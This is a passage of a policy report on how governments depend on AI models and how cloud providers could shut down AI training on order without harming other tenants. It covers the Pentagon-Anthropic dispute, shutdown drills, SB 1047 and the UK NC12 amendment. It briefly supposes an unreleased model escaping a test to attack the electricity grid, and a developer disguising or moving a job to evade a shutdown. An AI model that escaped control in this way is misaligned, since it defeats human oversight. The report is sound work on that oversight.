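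The outage reached public services hosted outside government regions. Mintlify (2025) lists Britain's tax authority (HMRC) and several gov.uk services among those affected. British departments run much of their everyday work in commercial regions, so they are exposed to the same faults as banks and shops.

On 25 January 2023, an engineer's change to one router disrupted Microsoft's worldwide network. Microsoft reported that some services in Azure Government, its government cloud, failed because they depended on the public version of Azure. An agency in a government region therefore needs to know which of its services still depend on the commercial cloud.

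### Which models agencies use

The Defense Department began using Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude became part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helps analysts search intelligence data and identify possible targets.

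By September 2026 Maven's users had moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that users preferred the new ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department also offers its staff several models for unclassified work through its GenAI.mil platform.

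Staff who only type questions into GenAI.mil could probably switch models without much trouble. One official told Vincent that the platform had no API and did not let users build agents. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. These limits make the platform less useful, but they also mean little other software would break if one of its models disappeared. Maven is different because the model is built into a larger system.

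Civilian agencies have a wide choice of models. In August 2026 AWS was offering government customers more than 20 authorised models through Bedrock, including models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Agencies are allowed to use these models but may not be doing so. Because Amazon runs these copies itself, they should remain available if the developer's account is suspended.

The British government also uses AI from several developers. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would get ChatGPT, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public website. Whether either service would keep working during a suspension depends on who runs the model.

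### The order to stop using Claude

The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows how long an agency may need to replace a model. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Defense Department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses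 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

The order was aimed at Anthropic's customers and did not suspend its computing, but Hegseth's announcement could have led to a suspension. It barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately, as quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts and sell computing to Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost the machines it used to serve customers and train models.

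The Justice Department later told a court that the designation was much narrower. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that it covered only military projects on which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor, and that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had already reacted to the broader version within days, by stopping their use of Claude for military work and starting to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

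The government had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal, and the courts reached different results. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one law in March. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling permanently blocked the measures before that court, including the order to all federal agencies, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

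The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised military work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, 17 former officials urged the court to reconsider (Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Under these two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the ban on its use by all federal agencies can't remain in force.

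### Seven months to replace one model

Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but putting new models into use was much slower. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department was still testing replacements for its classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

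On 10 September, 195 days after the President's order, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. The 180-day limit had expired eight days earlier. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The whole change took about 220 days.

Accounts of the last stage conflict. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude to analyse intelligence in early October, including for operations against Iran, as relayed in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). A former defence official told the BBC that removing such a deeply integrated model would be painful.

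Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael was similarly positive. Both had an interest in saying so, since Palantir sells Maven to the military and Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Even if they are right, the military was able to keep using Claude while it tested alternatives. In a sudden suspension, it might have to work without a model or use one it had barely tested.

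Seven months is also too long an estimate to apply to every agency. The Pentagon had to adapt classified systems and had little reason to hurry while Claude still worked. It would probably switch faster now because it has several models in place. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute with Anthropic.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

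An agency could protect an essential service by keeping its own copy of a model in a separate building. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026 by the American research institute RAND, proposes a facility that could house such a copy. RAND designed it to stop well-resourced foreign governments from stealing or tampering with AI models, but much of the same separation would also help a service survive a suspension.

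The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and controls some of the traffic between them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a design follows its rules. RAND says operators could build such facilities with proven technology, and it recommends them for national security and emergency response.

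If the facility had its own accounts and management software, suspending the developer's commercial account would not stop the model running there. A failure in the provider's commercial control plane should not stop it either. The facility would still depend on electricity and cooling, so an agency that could not tolerate an interruption would need a second site.

The facility does no training, unlike the sites described in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The standard covers a developer's whole operation at the same level of protection, Security Level 5. It places training and inference together in "weight enclaves", the most restricted areas, each within a single building. If an authority closed such a building to stop a training run, any government service running there could stop too.

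RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. An emergency service might accept those limits for a model that sorts incoming reports, but the design would not suit a model that has to search the web or work with frequently changing software. The copy would also become outdated during a long suspension, because the developer could not train a better one.

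## What preparation and what wording of an order would limit the harm to others?

Most of the protection for other customers has to be in place before an order arrives. A provider that keeps an up-to-date list of the developer's machines and has practised the shutdown could probably stop a training job in under half an hour without affecting anyone else's work. The order can help by naming the job and requiring the least disruptive method likely to succeed. Two proposed laws, California's SB 1047 and a UK amendment called NC12, would have made operators prepare for a shutdown, but neither would have required them to protect other customers.

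### A shutdown that staff can practise

The provider's first task is to list the machines that run each large training job. The list has to refresh every few minutes because schedulers and repair software can move work automatically. It should combine the scheduler's records with a check of what each machine is doing, since the two sometimes differ, as they did in Runway's pool. It should also show which switches, storage and breakers each machine shares with other tenants, so staff can see which of them a cruder method of suspension would affect. If the developer runs its own scheduler, the rental contract could require it to supply the list.

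Training and serving also need separate accounts, keys and storage, so that the provider can suspend one without the other. The products need their own copies of the finished models, but these are small by data centre standards. At 2 bytes per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 terabytes. Moving a large business between accounts could easily take weeks, so the provider can't leave the separation until an order arrives.

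When an order arrives, staff confirm that it is genuine, since a forged order would be an easy way to attack a developer. Two people then independently check the target by comparing the order with the customer's accounts and the current machine list. The shutdown tool lists everything it would stop, and does not proceed if the list includes another tenant's machines or the provider's own systems, or if any field is blank. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable allowance for these steps. Meanwhile, other staff can warn the grid operator and any tenants who share equipment with the job.

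Next, the provider saves the job's state in a checkpoint. For the two-trillion-parameter model, this would take between half a minute and five minutes, depending on how busy the storage is. If the developer's software doesn't write a checkpoint, the provider can instead protect the existing ones from deletion.

The provider then puts the job on hold, so that the scheduler can't restart it, and ends it. This should take a minute or two. Revoking the research accounts' keys keeps the developer from restarting the job elsewhere in the same cloud.

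For a very large job, or one on a small grid, the provider next runs filler calculations to lower the power draw in stages. The training has already stopped by then, so this doesn't delay compliance.

Staff verify that the job has stopped by checking traffic on the cluster network. A list of running programs is unreliable, because programs can keep running after a job has lost its connections. Staff also check that other tenants' services are normal and that the job hasn't reappeared at another site.

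If the job is still running, the provider moves to broader methods, first blocking the ports at the developer's servers, then switching those servers off remotely, and opening breakers only if both attempts fail. Staff should agree a time limit for each attempt in advance so they don't argue about it during an emergency.

The times below are partly estimates.

| Step | Time on the day | When to skip it |
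|---|---|---|
| Keep a machine list | None if current; perhaps hours if staff have to build it | Never; without it, only broad methods are left |
| Separate training and serving accounts | None if done in advance | If the order also covers the developer's products |
| Check the target twice | About 15 minutes | Shorten it only if minutes matter |
| Save the job's state | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | If further training is itself dangerous |
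| Hold and stop the job | 1 to 2 minutes | If the provider can't trust the scheduler |
| Lower power in stages | Up to about 16 minutes, after training stops | If the job is small compared with the grid |
| Verify | About 30 minutes | Never, though staff can escalate before they finish |
| Escalate | About 5 minutes for each narrower method | If the job has stopped |

Using the slowest of these figures, the training stops 22 minutes after the order arrives. Skipping the checkpoint would save at most five minutes. Skipping the second person's check might save ten, but a mistake would stop someone else's work and leave the training running. When a Cloudflare employee disabled the wrong service, the company took about an hour to find and reverse the error. If a mistake delays the shutdown by 60 minutes and the second check takes 10, the check makes the average shutdown faster only if it prevents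 a mistake in more than one case in six.

A practised team should make fewer mistakes than that, so the second check is mainly there to protect the customer whose work the provider might stop by accident. Taking ten minutes for the check would be hard to defend if a model were attacking a hospital's systems at that moment, but the provider would have no excuse for skipping it in a licence dispute.

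With the developer's agreement, a provider could rehearse most of this sequence during a planned stop, since engineers often stop large training jobs anyway. The provider would then find out whether its machine list was right. An ordinary stop wouldn't test the suspension of a very large account, so the provider would have to practise that separately, perhaps on a test account with thousands of simulated machines.

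### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's cluster. It passed both houses in August 2024. The governor vetoed it the following month, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and every version of the model that the developer controlled. Covered models were, broadly, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. When shutting a model down, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

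Companies that operated computing clusters had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control" if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This duty was broader than the developer's because it included the customer's smaller models and its products. The wording refers to the customer's own resources, so it should exclude other tenants' machines. But the operator had no duty to consider critical infrastructure or other tenants.

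The duty of care therefore fell on the developer, which may know that a hospital uses its model but usually doesn't know who shares its switches, storage or cooling. Only the operator could judge the risk to those customers. The duty was also limited to infrastructure whose loss would seriously affect security, the economy, health or safety in California. An online shop that lost its server wouldn't count, and a hospital in Texas probably wouldn't either.

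Government work was also unevenly protected. The developer's duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but the cluster operator's duties had no such exception.

SB 1047 would have required operators to be able to shut customers down, but it did not specify who could order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could have sued for an injunction, and a judge would largely have decided the wording of any order. An operator that broke the rules would have faced a civil penalty of at most $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million in total for related violations. A $50,000 penalty would give a large cloud company little reason to pay for regular drills.

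The bill's record-keeping rules would have helped an operator identify the customer, but not the machines that customer was using. Operators would have had to find out who their large customers were and assess whether they intended to train a covered model, repeating the assessment each time a customer returned.

### The UK's NC12

In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from several parties proposed a new clause for a UK cybersecurity bill. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations letting a minister directly order the shutdown of "data centres, or AI systems used or deployed by a data centre" in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such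 as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

NC12 went further than SB 1047 on preparation. Its regulations had to require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. A data centre also had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could resume operations. After a whole-site shutdown, that rule could have kept every tenant offline while the operator dealt with a problem that one customer had caused.

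The clause did not require the minister to spare other customers. The minister did not have to show that stopping one AI system would fail before closing a data centre, which affects far more people. Indirect limits came from the high threshold for an emergency, the duty to report to Parliament within seven days, and the general public law requirement that ministers act reasonably. The regulations could also have added a duty to protect other customers.

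The High Court could vary or cancel requirements and order compensation, but the clause provided for applications to the court only after the government had used separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises, because it believed that someone had broken the preparation rules or was about to. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order had no express route to compensation. The clause gave the "operator or provider" the right to apply and did not mention tenants. The court could make any order it thought fit, so it might have ordered compensation for them, but a tenant would have needed someone else to bring the case or a different legal route.

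NC12 would probably not have covered an unreleased model in training. It defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to organisations that run essential services, and a model in training is normally available only to the developer's staff. The definition of an emergency also included the phrase "used or deployed". If an unreleased model escaped from a test and attacked the electricity grid, the minister might therefore have had no power to close even the data centre that housed it. A court might read the phrase more broadly if thousands of the developer's British employees were already using the model. The drafters also seem to have had training in mind, because the preparation rules applied to data centres used for training.

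This gap could have increased the harm to others. Suppose a released model caused an emergency, and the minister also wanted to stop the training of its successor. The power over AI systems would not cover the successor, so the minister would have to close the whole data centre.

### Why the UK government said no

Supporters saw NC12 as a last resort against a very large danger. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the clause, quotes Sobel's argument that a superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain is badly unprepared. A day's lost service for other tenants is a small harm by comparison. The drills would have had some value even if no minister ever used the power.

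Members of the House of Lords took up the idea of a kill switch in September. In *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that they considered it a "vital safety net". A few days later, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported the view that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

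The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". It argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the BBC's report, also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

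This is a good objection to blocking access to a foreign model. It is weaker if the dangerous model runs in a British data centre, because closing the data centre would at least stop that copy. The Cabinet Office's quoted reasons also concern whether a shutdown would work, not whom else it would hurt. But if a shutdown is unlikely to work, there is less reason to make other tenants suffer for it. The government had already acknowledged how much was at stake for them when it presented the bill in the Lords. According to Hansard, it called data centres critical to nearly all economic activity and public services, including NHS patient records.

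On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. These powers might prevent some emergencies, but they would not help a provider stop a job that was already running.

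The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The prime minister was meanwhile calling for nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

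Tenants would need protection in a shutdown beyond the bill's rules on notifying customers. Data centre operators would have to tell affected customers about significant cybersecurity incidents, but only after sending the regulator a full report, which is due within 72 hours. An ordered shutdown probably would not count as such an incident. Even if it did, a tenant that needed to move an essential service within the hour could wait three days for an explanation.

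### Providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose a more selective role for providers. Providers would help secure AI systems, keep records of customers' computing, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Enforcement could mean refusing to run an unlicensed model or disabling a system that had become uncontrollable. They compare providers to airlines, which have to keep records on passengers, verify their identities and deny boarding in specified cases. The comparison suits a narrow order, because an airline can refuse one passenger and still carry the others.

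The proposal would address worries about proportionality mainly by regulating very few customers. The rules would apply only to those using computing on the scale of frontier AI, and providers would rely largely on information they already collect rather than read customers' code. This limits the burden of regulation, but not necessarily the side effects of a shutdown. A rule that applies to five developers can still stop the work of fifty other tenants if the provider enforces it by opening a circuit breaker. The milder measures in the proposal, such as turning off a single workload, protect those tenants better.

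Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme. The Cabinet Office's objection is similar, but Heim and colleagues treat this risk as a reason for governments to cooperate.

### Narrow or broad?

A narrow order names one training job and leaves everything else running, but the provider has to identify that job correctly. The developer might split the job up, move it, or disguise reinforcement learning as ordinary inference. A broad order closes an account, a building or a whole site, so the provider doesn't need to know which machines are doing what. More people lose service, and the order may still fail to stop the training, because some training jobs can continue in other buildings when one is shut down.

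A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to start with the broad order. Let p be the chance that a narrow order misses the job, D the harm done while the job keeps running until the provider tries a broad shutdown, and H the harm that the broad shutdown does to others. Starting narrow costs, on average, p × (D + H), and starting broad costs H. Starting broad is therefore better only if

D > H × (1 − p) ÷ p.

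If a narrow order fails one time in ten, starting with a broad order is better only when the harm from delay is more than nine times the harm to other customers. If the narrow order fails half the time, the harm from delay only has to exceed the harm to them. This assumes that a narrow order harms no one else, that a broad one always works, and that the provider notices when the narrow one has failed.

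Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of these quantities. Someone who fears that a model could escape within minutes will put D very high and want the building closed at once, while someone thinking of a missing licence will put D near zero. Preparation lowers p, which makes a narrow order reasonable in more dangerous situations. On a campus with only one known user, H is already low, at least if the developer's products run elsewhere.

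One order can allow for both approaches. It could name the developer and the model, and require the provider to stop training that model at every site where the provider runs it. It should state whether "training" includes the machines that generate practice answers, whether the developer's products may continue, and whether there is time for a final checkpoint. It should also tell the provider to stop machines without deleting them or their data.

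The order could then require the provider to use the narrowest method likely to work before the deadline. The provider could use a broader method if the narrower one failed, or if it recorded good reasons to expect that the narrower one would fail or cause a dangerous delay. Without the second exception, a provider might waste time on a method it knew would fail.

The order needs terms that protect other tenants. It could require the provider to warn them before using a method that would stop their work, and to give them time to move essential services if the emergency allowed. It could also let them restart as soon as their own equipment was safe, without waiting for the investigation into the developer. The law authorizing the order could let them claim compensation directly from the government. If the provider had to pay for their losses itself, it might hesitate to use a broad method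 even when nothing else would work.
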